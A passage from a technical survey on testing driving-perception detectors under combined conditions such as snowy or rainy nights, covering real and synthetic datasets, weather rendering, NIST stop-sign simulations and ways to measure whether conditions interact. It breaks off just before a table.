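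The grid also confounds weather with time of day. About 43% of the fog, rain and snow images were taken at night, compared with a third of the clear images. The model scores 10.0 points lower at night, so this imbalance alone would put the clear score roughly one point ahead of the others (0.095 × 10.0). The clear score is 3.4 points above the rain score, so the imbalance could explain more than a quarter of that gap. Reporting all eight cells separately would fix this without extra effort, but the published scores are broken down only by weather and, separately, by day or night.

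The other confounds are harder to remove. The most thorough remedy is to drive the same routes in every condition, as was done for the four routes in the 25-scenario dataset. For night and snow, that means four drives per route, and the team can choose the date only for the two without snow. If a busy city street rarely gets thick fog, a cell could stay empty for years.

An easier remedy is to label more images from the clear-weather drive that MUSES already includes. Only 500 clear daytime images have labels, while 2,000 images from bad weather or night do, so most of those 2,000 cannot each have their own labelled clear daytime image of the same place. Labelling one for each of the 250 snowy night images would take about 750 hours at the rate for easy images. The tester could then compare the model's output for the same kerbs, signs and buildings, though cars and pedestrians would still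 differ between the two drives. The comparison would also measure only the total effect of night and snow, not their interaction.

The tester can also restrict the comparison to what the cells have in common, for example cars less than 30 metres away on rural roads. This needs no new recording, but it discards data, and there are few fog images to begin with. It also leaves out the pedestrian at 40 metres.

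### Sorting existing datasets by their tags

Searching for combinations in images that someone else has already recorded and labelled takes much less time than recording new ones. BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos and images, has tags for weather and time of day, so a tester can filter for snowy nights. But it has no lidar, no event camera and no matching drives in clear conditions, so its labellers could mark only what they could see in the degraded images. The images for each combination of conditions also show whatever streets the drivers happened to be on.

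Tags also hide differences in severity. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used weather tags to sort BDD100K and two other datasets into normal and bad weather to test a monitor. They kept only conditions with strong visible effects, because light rain or snow can be hard to tell from normal weather. This makes the two groups easier to separate, but it leaves out milder weather that cars also have to drive through.

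Reporting results by a single factor can hide the effect of a combination, such as fog at night. Khairy and Elias report their results on the DAWN dataset by weather only, and cleaning up the images before detection slightly lowered their score in fog. They attribute this to night images, in which the fog filter treats headlights as haze and makes the scene too dark. In one such image, the detector found every labelled object before the clean-up and none afterwards. The fog score combines these images with daytime ones, on which the filter can work well.

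Diverse-Weather, a popular benchmark for detectors trained in a single condition, groups its images by both time of day and weather. Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization*, list five subsets and use the clear daytime images for training.

| Diverse-Weather | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dusk | No | Yes | No |
| Night | Yes | Yes | No |

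The rainy night subset captures a real shift in both light and weather, which makes the benchmark more useful than a set of single conditions. However, the benchmark has no rainy daytime scenes, so it lacks one of the four combinations of light and weather needed to measure the interaction between night and rain. Dusk scenes can't replace them because the light also differs from daylight.

A tester could look for rainy days in BDD100K to fill the gap, provided the new images match the old ones in camera, location and labelling rules. It is also worth checking how the rainy images were made, because Heidari and Guo do not distinguish recorded rain from rain that software has drawn onto a dry scene, and a detector may react differently to the two.

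### Night and precipitation in newer datasets

*K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) includes real precipitation at night. Its 58 sequences include at least six with sleet at night, totalling 3,583 frames, and at least three with rain at night, totalling 1,793. These frame counts are much larger than the 250 snowy nights in MUSES, but the frames come from continuous recordings at about ten per second, so the six sleet sequences amount to six minutes of driving. For most purposes, the number of sequences is a better guide to the size of a cell than the number of frames.

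In the snow sequences, time of day is confounded with other conditions. At least four were recorded on highways at night and at least five on city streets by day. Two of the night sequences (1,041 frames in total) have light snow, while two of the daytime ones (1,196 frames in total) have heavy snow. A detector could therefore do better at night because the snow was lighter or the road simpler. Weather is also confounded with location, since sequences 1 to 20 are from the city of Daejeon and the rest, including all the sleet and snow sequences, are from Gangwon Province.

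K-Radar labels objects with three-dimensional boxes, but some boxes are missing. *DinoRADE* reports correct detections of objects that have no matching box, especially parked and oncoming vehicles.

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test built from K-Radar, with more than 1,400 training frames and 1,300 test frames. The frames include rain, sleet, snow and fog, by day and by night. The test has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The main paper breaks the frames down by weather and leaves the day and night counts to a supplement. The scores are also broken down only by weather, so there is no separate result for snowy nights.

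DSERT-RoLL, a 2026 dataset, was recorded with event, colour and thermal cameras, radar and two lidars, so it can support labelling of things an ordinary camera cannot see. Becker and colleagues use its scenes of heavy snow, heavy rain and dense fog, but their main paper does not break these down by time of day or give the size of each subset. A tester would first have to count the snowy night scenes from the dataset's own tags before relying on it for that condition.

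Unlike MUSES and most detection datasets, ObsDriveBench records whether the camera, the lidar and the radar can each observe an object fully, partly or not at all. With such labels, a tester could separate pedestrians the detector missed from those who did not appear in the camera image. Asking people to judge every object three times would be slow, so Yan and colleagues had two vision-language models draft the labels and a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refine them. Human annotators then checked the resulting questions.

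It is hard to say how far to trust the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refined the labels, also took the finished test and chose the official answer to only 64% of the questions about what the camera could observe. It may have had less information during the test, since the labelling prompt included the objects' true positions. The human checkers' corrections do not explain the disagreement, because they passed 99.96% of the questions in that category. A tester who wants to use these labels for a monitor should first have people independently label a sample of the snowy night objects and see how often they agree.

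## Building combined conditions by simulation and image synthesis

A tester who cannot record enough snowy nights can make them artificially. This also avoids much of the labelling problem, because software that places a pedestrian in a scene can label his position even if snow and darkness hide him completely. But the detector's score then depends on how well the software imitates snow and darkness.

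### Rendering the whole scene

A driving simulator builds a street from three-dimensional models and calculates what a camera on a virtual car would record. Light and weather are settings, so a tester can produce every combination of them on the same streets.

*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) uses the open-source simulator CARLA. For each drive, the software picks one of six times of day, nine kinds of weather, three vehicle densities and three pedestrian densities, all with equal probability. It then picks exact values within those categories, such as the height of the sun, and holds them fixed for 50 seconds of driving. Each of the 54 combinations of time and weather appears in about 79 of the 4,250 drives. About 470 drives have rain at night, compared with at least three in K-Radar, which was recorded on real roads.

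The levels need checking before use. "Heavy rain" in SHIFT also includes full cloud and a little fog, so a tester cannot separate the effect of the rain from that of the cloud and fog. "Dark night" puts the sun 4 or 5 degrees below the horizon, which is still twilight outdoors. Measuring the brightness of the rendered images is safer than relying on the level's name.

*AVOID*, by Jeong, Song and colleagues (2025), crosses seven kinds of weather with six times of day to test how well models find obstacles lying in the road. All 42 combinations occur, but the test split has only 1,134 frames, an average of 27 per combination. The dataset also has few pedestrians, because the car had to be free to swerve around the obstacles. *Adver-City*, by Karvat and Givigi (2024), includes heavy rain with fog among its six conditions. Both datasets were made in the CARLA simulator, and neither contains snow.

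*MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) includes snow at night. The rendering engine follows light from its sources through the scene and simulates individual raindrops and snowflakes, so in principle nearby lamps light the flakes. It also models how the camera sensor turns photons into pixel values. About a third of the 10,413 images show night, and the fog, rain and snow come in two strengths, which the team chose by eye.

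The Faster R-CNN detector scored 39.9 mAP in MUAD's normal conditions, 25.0 in medium-strength bad weather and 14.0 in the strongest. Both bad-weather scores combine fog, rain and snow, by day and by night. The strongest set has 602 images without unfamiliar objects, so if the three kinds of weather are equally common, about 67 of them show snowy nights. The training images have normal weather but appear to include nights, so for a model trained on them, a snowy night would change only one factor, the weather.

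### Why the order of effects matters

Many researchers start from real photographs instead and add the weather afterwards. For fog or haze, the standard formula is

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

Here J is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, and d is the distance to the object it shows. The extinction coefficient β determines t, the share of light that gets through the fog over that distance. A is the airlight, the brightness of fog so thick that it hides everything. The first term is the light that reaches the camera from the scene, and the second is the light added by the fog. Falling snow has a similar effect but also adds visible flakes.

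By day, the sky lights the fog fairly evenly, so A is a single number for the whole image. At night it is not, and the second term has to change. The veil becomes the sum of the light that the air scatters towards the camera from every distance s along the line of sight:

veil = ∫₀^d β L(s) e^(−βs) ds,

where L(s) describes how brightly the lamps light the air at that distance. If L(s) is constant and equal to A, the integral gives A(1 − t), the daytime veil. Light from headlamps weakens roughly as e^(−βs)/s², so most of their veil comes from the first few metres of the beam. A street lamp adds a bright patch around itself. J changes as well, because the headlights have to shine through the snow to reach the pedestrian.

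Adding a snowy haze to a clear daytime photograph and then darkening the result to a hundredth of its brightness (c = 0.01) gives a pixel value of cJt + cA(1 − t). This darkens the scene term, cJt, and the haze term, cA(1 − t), equally, so a pedestrian has the same relative contrast with the background as in daytime snow.

Darkening a daytime image before adding haze gives each pixel a brightness of cJt + A(1 − t), where J is its clear-air brightness, c is the darkening factor, t is the fraction of light that passes through the haze and A is the brightness of the haze at its thickest. The result is a black street behind haze as bright as in daytime. Adding the haze first and then darkening would make the pixel dimmer by (1 − c)A(1 − t). If visibility is 500 metres and a pedestrian is 40 metres away, t is 79% and the difference is about 0.21A. With c at 1%, a dark coat with a clear-air brightness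 of 0.05A would contribute only 0.0004A, so the haze would be more than 500 times as bright as the coat. Lowering A to suit the night removes the excess brightness, but the haze still thickens smoothly with distance, as in daylight, and has no glare from nearby flakes.

Darkening a daytime photograph also gives it too little noise, because dividing every pixel by 100 keeps the daytime signal-to-noise ratio. The street lamps and headlights in the photograph are probably off, too.

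It is more realistic to add effects in the order that light meets them. The software should switch on the lamps, light the surfaces and the snowflakes, and then fade and scatter the light in the air. It should then add drops or dirt on the windscreen, and finally the sensor's exposure limits and noise.

### Adding effects to photographs

Tran-Le, Patel and colleagues (2025) took about 50,000 photographs from five driving datasets and made 12 altered versions of each, which they call the Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset. For haze, they generate a cloudy random pattern, blur it and blend it into the photograph. For raindrops, they draw small blurred shapes that imitate lenses. For the harder changes, they use one generative model to turn day into night or add rain, and give another the instruction "Make it winter" before overlaying snow.

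Four of the 12 versions combine effects: haze with raindrops, haze with night, rain with raindrops, and a cracked windscreen with sun flare. Only haze with night combines weather and darkness. As Tran-Le and colleagues describe it, the haze does not thicken with distance, and lamps do not brighten it.

| mAP in the dataset | Unaltered | Haze | Night | Haze and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv6-l6 | 46.9 | 43.0 | 39.4 | 38.4 |
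| YOLOv8-x | 38.4 | 34.9 | 30.1 | 28.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.7 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 27.3 |

YOLOv6-l6 loses 3.9 points in haze, 7.5 at night and 8.5 in both together, less than the 11.4-point sum of the separate losses. All 12 detectors show this pattern. It may be due more to how the images were synthesized than to fog itself, since real fog at night glows around every lamp and could make the combined loss much larger.

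The synthetic snow looks too mild. It lowers YOLOv6-l6's score by only 1.2 points, or less than 3%. In MUSES, real snow lowered a segmentation model's score by about 14% relative to clear weather, even though that model had trained on snow. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scores differ.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Nights Ahead*, avoid turning day into night by starting from 2,000 photographs that were taken at night. The lamps and the sensor noise are then already real. To build their AllWeatherNight dataset, they first add a glow around the lamps:

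X_glow = aX + b(L ∗ K).

X is the photograph, L is a map of its light sources, and K describes how the air spreads a point of light. The operation ∗ applies that spread to every source, and a and b are blending weights. They then add the weather:

X_final = X_glow + Σ w·G(X_glow).

The sum runs over the chosen effects, which can be haze, rain streaks, raindrops on the lens and snow, and G generates each one. The weight w is 1 for raindrops. For the other effects, it is a map of how brightly lit each part of the image is, so snow appears brighter under a street lamp than in a dark corner.

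This works less well for headlights. The map comes from the photograph, where an unlit road 40 metres away is black. Headlights would brightly light a flake 4 metres from the car, but the map makes it as dark as the road behind it, so it almost disappears. The images therefore probably understate backscatter where it matters most for detecting the pedestrian in the dark coat. Because the effects are added together, the haze also does not dim the flakes behind it.

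Liu and colleagues had ten volunteers rank four versions of the images, and the version with both the glow and the light-dependent weather ranked highest. Four image-restoration models trained on that version also produced better results on real photographs, as measured by an automatic quality score. These findings are decent evidence that the images look right and are useful for training, but they do not show that a detector would miss the same pedestrians in them as on a real snowy night.

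### Translating images with generative models

A generative model can learn what snow looks like from real footage, without a formula for it. But nobody can film the same traffic in both snow and clear weather, so there are no matching pairs to learn from.

Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, start with a real video of bad weather and generate a clear version to pair with it. They use an image editor to turn the first frame into a clear scene, and a video model to extend the clear look to the remaining frames. To keep the scene in place, they guide the video model with outlines and depths extracted from the original after removing the falling rain or snow. They then train their own model to turn the artificial clear video back into the real one, so that it learns from real splashes, wiper strokes and settled snow.

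The artificial clear videos lack the glare and motion blur of real ones. To fix this, the team uses the trained model to add bad weather to real clear videos, then trains the model on these pairs to remove it. The improved model makes more realistic clear versions of the original bad-weather videos, and training continues on those.

A final stage rewards the model for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in place. The reward is the overlap between the areas that a segmentation program assigns to them before and after the edit. Ning and colleagues calculate it on outputs that keep the original weather, since snow can hide an object without moving it.

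This stage raised the average overlap from 0.54 to 0.69, which is still too low for a tester to assume that the old labels fit. The overlap does not measure the share of objects that moved, because even a small shift in a thin lane marking lowers it a lot. If the model erases a pedestrian, the test wrongly counts a miss, and if it invents one, the test counts a reasonable detection as a false alarm. People should check a sample of the translated images before scoring a detector on them.

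The 7,000 bad-weather training videos cover fog, rain and snow. Ning and colleagues show that the model can also turn day into night and produce dense snowfall over a road full of puddles, but they give only examples of this, without scores. Their main comparison uses a vision-language model to judge realism and doesn't test whether a detector makes the same errors on generated video as in real snow.

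### The NIST stop-sign experiments

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses CARLA to test whether detectors recognise a stop sign early enough for a car to brake. The virtual car approaches the sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) on a straight road. Five detectors process the same images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. All five were trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, with no extra training on CARLA images.

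| Setting | Levels in the first set of runs |
|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Precipitation | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Fog density | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Direction of the sun | 0°, 120°, 240° |
| Height of the sun | −10°, 23°, 57° |
| How much of the sign is hidden | None, low, moderate, high |

The team ran every combination, which makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs. There is no snow, and the precipitation is rain.

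**The stopping-distance criterion.** The stopping distance is the distance the car covers while reacting plus the braking distance. For a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.75, this is about 26 metres, and the team used 25.55. A run is safe if the average confidence of the five detectors reaches 0.75 before the car is within that distance of the sign, and doesn't drop below 0.75 afterwards. Any confidence below 0.20 counts as zero.

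Unlike mAP, this criterion measures something a driver would care about. It is strict in one respect. If one detector misses the sign completely, the other four must average 0.94 to compensate, even though a car using only the best of the five might have stopped in time.

Vassilev and colleagues apply the dry-road stopping distance to every run, which is too lenient for rain. They calculate that a car on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25 needs 50.7 metres to stop. The earliest readings they quote are from about 44 metres away, which would be too late on that road.

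Of the settings tested, fog and the height of the sun had the largest effect on the detectors. A heatmap for YOLOv8 shows how much its confidence varied at each combination of three fog levels and three sun heights, with 108 runs per combination. Confidence varied most with the densest fog and the sun 10 degrees below the horizon.

The heatmap does not show that fog and darkness make each other worse, because the worst square would be in the same corner if their effects simply added up. Variation is also an awkward measure of failure, since a detector that misses the sign in every run shows no variation. Vassilev and colleagues themselves warn that low disagreement with low average confidence means all the models are failing.

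They describe four runs from this set in detail. In each, a parked ambulance partly hides the sign.

| Run | Conditions | Distance at which average confidence reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | Clear day | 13.6 m |
| 325 | Rain at night | About 12.6 m |
| 330 | Rain and some cloud by day | 11–12 m |
| 689 | Cloud, rain and fog at night | 11–12 m |

All four fail by a wide margin, but the ambulance accounts for most of the delay. Adding cloud, rain, fog and darkness delays recognition by only about two more metres. To learn how the weather affects recognition, a tester would look at the runs where the sign is fully visible.

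A second set of 1,056 runs extended the weather settings to CARLA's limits and added more obstacles, such as trees, poles and graffiti. Experiment 156 had full cloud, maximum rain, 57% fog and the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, with a tree partly covering the sign. At the stopping distance, average confidence was about 0.70, just short of the 0.75 threshold. It rose above the threshold at 19.6 metres, dropped well below it, and became steady only at about 8 metres. A car that started braking at the first peak might have released the brakes when the confidence fell. Because the run combined the tree with the weather, it is unclear which of them caused the instability.

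The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign that a person was partly blocking. At 10 mph, average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres away, then recovered. At 25 mph, confidence stayed near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres, and reached 0.75 at about 13 metres.

These two drives support the simulated results on partly hidden signs. Vassilev and colleagues conclude more broadly that the simulation reflects perception on real roads, but they report no bad weather on either drive. They also list simplified weather and the lack of motion blur among CARLA's limitations. The results for fog and darkness therefore still need to be checked on real roads.

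### Checking synthetic conditions against real ones

A tester can check whether synthetic snowy nights can replace real ones by running the same detectors on both. MUSES has real images of snowy nights and, for each night, a clear-weather drive along the same route. The tester can turn a clear image into a snowy night and compare it with a real one from the same place, although the traffic will differ.

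The comparison should cover both the ranking of the detectors and the size of their losses. For example, real snowy nights might cut one detector's recall from 80% to 45% and another's from 75% to 35%, while synthetic snowy nights cut recall only to 65% and 60%. The synthetic images would preserve the ranking but understate each loss by more than half. They could help in choosing a detector, but not in estimating how often it misses pedestrians.

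Each drop in score should be measured against a clear-day score on the same kind of image, because synthetic images can differ from real ones even without bad weather. Franchi and colleagues trained a segmentation model on the synthetic dataset MUAD and tested it on Cityscapes, which contains real street images. The model scored 16.7 mIoU, compared with 76.8 for the same kind of model trained on Cityscapes. Adjusting MUAD's colours to match those in Cityscapes raised the score to 32.1.

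A matching ranking is weak evidence if there are few detectors. Two unrelated tests would rank three detectors in the same order one time in six, and six detectors one time in 720. Detectors with similar scores could also easily swap ranks by chance on the real images, because the publicly labelled snowy nights in MUSES probably show only about 80 pedestrians, if people are as common in them as in XWOD's snow images.

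Sun and colleagues made part of this comparison, using BDD100K for the real images. For each dataset, they trained three object detectors and three segmentation models on clear daytime images and tested them on the other conditions. The models ranked similarly on both datasets, and their performance dropped in a similar pattern. This supports using SHIFT to compare methods, but it does not show how a detector trained on real roads would score in the simulator, because no model was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. They also changed only the weather or only the time of day, although SHIFT contains combinations of the two.

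The same study also compared calibration, and the results were less reassuring. The table gives the expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) for segmentation models trained on clear-day images. "Single model" uses the model's ordinary confidence, "dropout" averages predictions from several passes with random parts of the model switched off, and "ensemble" averages predictions from several models.

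| Calibration error, % | Rain, SHIFT | Rain, BDD100K | Fog, SHIFT | Fog, BDD100K | Night, SHIFT | Night, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 64.3 | 7.7 | 48.8 | 9.7 | 64.7 | 48.6 |
| Dropout | 10.0 | 11.4 | 20.8 | 13.0 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| Ensemble | 8.9 | 11.8 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 36.9 | 39.8 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods in the simulator carries over to real images. This holds at night and for the average over all the shifted conditions, but not in rain and fog, where the single model is the worst calibrated of the three in the simulator and the best on real roads. Someone who used SHIFT to choose a confidence estimate for rain would therefore have picked the wrong one.

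None of these studies compares detectors on synthetic and real snow at night. MUAD and MUSES both contain images of snow at night, so a first comparison would need no new recordings. Until someone makes that comparison, synthetic snowy nights are more useful for finding gross failures and deciding what to record than for estimating a miss rate.

When tested on synthetic images, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar input may react to traces of the rendering or the generative model instead of the snow, which would make it look better than it is. As a further control, the tester can put clear daytime photographs through the same software with instructions to leave the weather unchanged. If the monitor raises alarms on those images too, its alarms on the synthetic snowy nights are not evidence that it would recognise a real snowy night.

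## Measuring whether conditions make each other worse

Test results are usually worst where the most bad conditions combine, as in Vassilev and colleagues' heatmap of fog and sun height. This can happen even if the conditions don't interact. To find out whether night and snow make each other worse, a tester has to compare the combined score with the score expected if they didn't interact, and there is more than one reasonable way to calculate that expected score.

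### Two expected scores

Let C be the score on clear days, N on clear nights, S on snowy days and B on snowy nights, when both conditions are present. The additive rule sums the two losses:

expected B = C − (C − N) − (C − S) = N + S − C.

The multiplicative rule multiplies the shares of the clear-day score that the detector retains in each condition:

expected B = C × (N/C) × (S/C) = N·S/C.

Under either rule, the interaction is the expected score minus the actual one. A positive interaction means that the conditions make each other worse.

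Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians on a clear day, a recall of 80%, but only 50 on a clear night and 60 on a snowy day. If darkness and snow hide different pedestrians, the detector loses 30 + 20 = 50 of the original 80 on a snowy night and finds 30, which is the additive expectation. If snow instead hides the same share of otherwise detectable pedestrians at night as by day (20 of 80, or a quarter), the detector loses a quarter of the 50 and finds 37.5, which is the multiplicative expectation.

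If the detector finds 34, it does 4 points better than the additive rule predicts and 3.5 points worse than the multiplicative rule predicts. From the same four scores, a tester using the additive rule could report that night and snow partly offset each other, while a tester using the multiplicative rule could report that they make each other worse.

This can happen whenever both conditions lower the score, because the multiplicative expectation is then higher than the additive one by (C − N)(C − S)/C, which is 7.5 points here. A score below the additive expectation is worse than expected under both rules, and a score above the multiplicative expectation is better than expected under both.

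A score below 30 would also mean that the combination hides some pedestrians whom the detector finds in each condition alone, provided that the same pedestrians appear in all four cells and that the detector finds no one in either condition alone whom it misses on a clear day. Backscatter could hide them, since it requires both headlights and snowflakes.

The additive rule suits questions about harm because it measures the interaction as extra misses per hundred pedestrians. When the losses are large, it can predict impossible results. If a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians on a clear day, 30 at night and 40 in snow, the rule predicts that it will find −10 on a snowy night.

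The multiplicative rule never predicts a score below zero, but its prediction depends on whether the tester multiplies the shares found or the shares missed. In the example, the detector misses 20% of pedestrians on a clear day, 50% at night and 40% in snow. Snow doubles the miss rate by day, so multiplying misses doubles the night rate to 100%, and the actual 66% in snow at night looks far better than expected. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies odds instead and would predict a miss rate of 73%. Testers should publish all four scores so that readers can apply whichever rule they need.

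### Driving policies in the VISTA simulator

Mallak and Maalouf, who defined the five-factor grid, also measured what happens when several factors change at once. They ran their driving policies, the programs that steer from camera images, in VISTA, a simulator that builds scenes from recordings of real drives and adjusts the view as the simulated car moves. For each configuration, they ran 100 episodes of 200 steps at 30 steps per second, so an episode lasts less than seven seconds. An episode is a success if the simulator doesn't stop it early.

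The policies lost on average 31.15% of their accuracy when moved from rural to urban roads, 31.00% when moved from day to night, and 28.63% when both changed. The additive rule predicts a combined loss of 62.15%, and the multiplicative rule predicts 1 − 0.6885 × 0.6900, or about 52.5%. The actual combined loss was much smaller than either prediction, and smaller than the loss from either change alone.

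Averages can mix results from different policies and cells, but Mallak and Maalouf also give all four scores for one policy. The policy uses image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained model, and was trained only on rural scenes with cars on dry summer days.

| Score, % | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100.0 | 92.1 |
| Urban | 60.6 | 84.8 |

The additive rule predicts 52.7% for urban nights and the multiplicative rule predicts 55.8%, but the actual score is about 30 points higher. The same thing happens with animals on the road instead of cars, where the policy scores 97.3% on rural days, 86.2% on rural nights, 63.6% on urban days and 86.0% on urban nights.

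Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting restores edges that the policies rely on. This is plausible, but rain also raises the urban daytime score, from 60.6% to 80.7%, and street lighting is less likely to explain that. Alternatively, the dry daytime city scenes may be unusually hard. VISTA's scenes come from real drives, so a change of condition may also bring a change of street. If so, part of the apparent interaction between city and darkness comes from differences between routes.

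The loss was much larger in other combinations, reaching 81.02% from spring days to summer nights and 82.62% when animals also replaced cars. Mallak and Maalouf say season and night together cause a much greater loss than the sum of their separate losses, but checking this requires knowing the daytime loss from spring to summer. The seasonal losses they quote in the text include 15.23% from summer to spring and 84.63% from autumn to spring.

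The loss from spring to summer can't be inferred from the loss from summer to spring, because shifts are not symmetric. The loss was 31.00% from day to night but 67.4% from night to day. If a spring-trained policy loses 31.00% at night, the combined loss of 81.02% is more than additive only if the daytime loss from spring to summer is less than 50.0%, and more than multiplicative if that loss is less than 72.5%.

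A policy trained on spring days still scored 76.96% on average after one change in conditions, so a 50% loss from the season alone would be well above its average loss. The combined loss is therefore probably greater than the sum of the separate losses, though a single change could have been much worse than the average.

The table gives average accuracy by the number of factors changed. CLIP and DINO are two more pretrained models. The ViT (vision transformer) and CNN (convolutional network) policies learned only from the driving images.

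| Accuracy, % | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 features | 88.96 | 87.55 | 89.82 |
| CLIP features | 86.89 | 84.77 | 89.18 |
| DINO features | 86.20 | 81.86 | 85.33 |
| ViT, no pretrained features | 63.28 | 56.28 | 49.43 |
| ViT, no pretrained features, 16 frames | 60.51 | 46.32 | 36.91 |
| CNN, no pretrained features | 40.88 | 40.66 | 39.20 |

Pretrained features help. Mallak and Maalouf write in one summary that policies using them stay above about 85% with two or three changes. That figure is slightly too high, since the DINO policy falls to 81.86% with two.

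All three pretrained policies do better on average with three changes than with two. Mallak and Maalouf take this as evidence that factors interact, but the averages cover different cells. For the BLIP-2 policy, the averages for one, two and three changes are simple means of five, seven and three cells. The one-change and two-change averages each include a dry urban day, where this policy does worst, and the three-change average does not. Without those two cells, the averages are 96.1%, 91.6% and 89.8%, so the policy no longer does better with three changes than with two.

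Results for combined conditions also matter when choosing training data. A ViT policy trained on snowy winter days scored 97.95% after one change in conditions, while a similar one trained on dry summer days scored 65.48%. After two changes, they were almost level, at 49.14% and 50.04%. Someone who tested only single changes would have expected the winter policy to keep its lead.

These experiments measure driving performance, which depends on both perception and control. A policy can finish a seven-second run without detecting a pedestrian on the pavement, or it can detect the road correctly but steer badly. The size of the loss in driving performance therefore doesn't show whether an object detector would fail in the same conditions.

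Mallak and Maalouf give night and snow as an example of the interactions they want to study, but their main results table includes snow only by day. An appendix plot covers joint changes of season, weather and time, which could include rainy or snowy nights, but the paper's text gives no result for snow at night.

### Detector scores on Diverse-Weather

The Diverse-Weather results show perception in more detail, for detectors trained on clear daytime images. One Faster R-CNN result and the table's last row come from *GIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting large pretrained vision models to detection. The other Faster R-CNN result comes from Heidari and Guo. The scores for YOLOv12-L and RF-DETR-L, two recent real-time detectors, come from *RT-SDGOD* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The last two columns show the results of applying the two rules to the first three scores.

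| mAP50 | Clear day | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Additive expectation | Multiplicative expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, in GIFT | 56.2 | 35.8 | 28.0 | 14.2 | 7.6 | 17.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, in Heidari and Guo | 48.1 | 34.4 | 26.0 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 18.6 |
| YOLOv12-L | 62.7 | 48.1 | 40.1 | 22.4 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| RF-DETR-L | 68.6 | 56.4 | 52.6 | 33.5 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
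| GIFT | 76.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 53.2 | 54.9 |

In *GIFT*, Faster R-CNN scores 14.2 on rainy nights, which is 6.6 points better than the additive expectation and 3.6 points worse than the multiplicative one. Whether rain and night appear to make each other worse therefore depends on which rule is used to combine their separate effects.

The additive result also depends heavily on the clear-day score. For Faster R-CNN, Heidari and Guo's clear-day score differs from the one in *GIFT* by 8.1 points, while the other three scores differ by two points or less. With Heidari and Guo's figures, the additive interaction is close to zero. Anyone calculating an interaction should take all four scores from the same training run.

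The newer detectors do worse than expected by both rules. On rainy nights, all nine real-time detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested score 2.8 to 6.9 points below the additive expectation. Faster R-CNN may look better by the additive rule only because its score has little room to fall further. It already loses half its score in rain at dusk, and a score cannot go below zero.

The nine detectors all ran on the same images, so their results are not independent. If the rainy night subset happens to contain difficult streets, every detector's score will drop. Still, the detectors' agreement makes it unlikely that the result comes from one detector's design.

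Zhang and colleagues also report miss rates for RF-DETR-L, so the result can be checked without mAP. The model misses 8.6% of objects on clear days, 11.9% on clear nights, 16.9% in rain at dusk and 26.7% in rain at night. The additive rule predicts 20.2% for rain at night. Multiplying the relative changes in the share of objects found gives 19.9%, and doing the same with miss rates gives 23.4%. The actual rate is higher than all three predictions.

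A model's score in combined conditions can rise with little change in the interaction between them. Zhang and colleagues' training method raised RF-DETR-L's score on rainy nights by 5.5 points, to 39.0. But it also improved the scores on clear nights and in rain at dusk, so the additive interaction fell only from 6.9 to 6.3 points.

The rain scores come from dusk rather than day, and some of the loss is probably due to the weaker light. If so, a true rainy-day score would be higher and would raise the expected score for rainy nights, so the newer detectors would fall even further short of it. Under the additive rule, Faster R-CNN's result in *GIFT* would change sign if it scored more than 34.6 on rainy days, compared with the 28.0 it scores in rain at dusk.

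The rain is also artificial. According to *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026), the dusk images are renderings based on BDD100K's dawn and dusk photographs, and the rainy night images are synthesised from the clear night ones, so the interaction may partly reflect how the software renders rain in the dark. In Tran-Le and colleagues' synthetic images, by contrast, YOLOv6-l6 lost less performance in haze at night than either rule predicts.

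The way the images were made suggests how to fix the comparison. A tester could run the same detectors on dry dawn and dusk photographs from BDD100K, adding the one missing combination of light (dusk or night) and weather (dry or rain). The tester could then measure how rain interacts with the change from dusk to night, without rainy daytime images.

The subsets also differ greatly in size. Zhang and colleagues list 26,158 test images of clear nights but only 2,494 of rainy nights. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) says that average precision tends to fall as a test set grows, so it uses 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy conditions. Drawing the same number of images from each cell removes this problem but discards data.

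### Rain and lighting on a test track

On a test track, researchers can keep the road and the objects the same while changing the weather. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents recordings from the Virginia Smart Roads, where towers along the track produce rain. A car drove towards a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian, recording 1,231 images from 4 to about 250 metres away. The conditions were a clear day, a rainy day, a rainy night and a rainy night with street lamps.

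Their measure reflects what a car needs better than mAP does. For each image, they multiply the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and the true one. They then estimate how the mean and spread of this product change with distance. The reliable distance is the farthest distance at which the product has at least a minimum probability of exceeding a chosen threshold. The final score averages the reliable distance over a range of thresholds and minimum probabilities. The table shows two of the five detectors.

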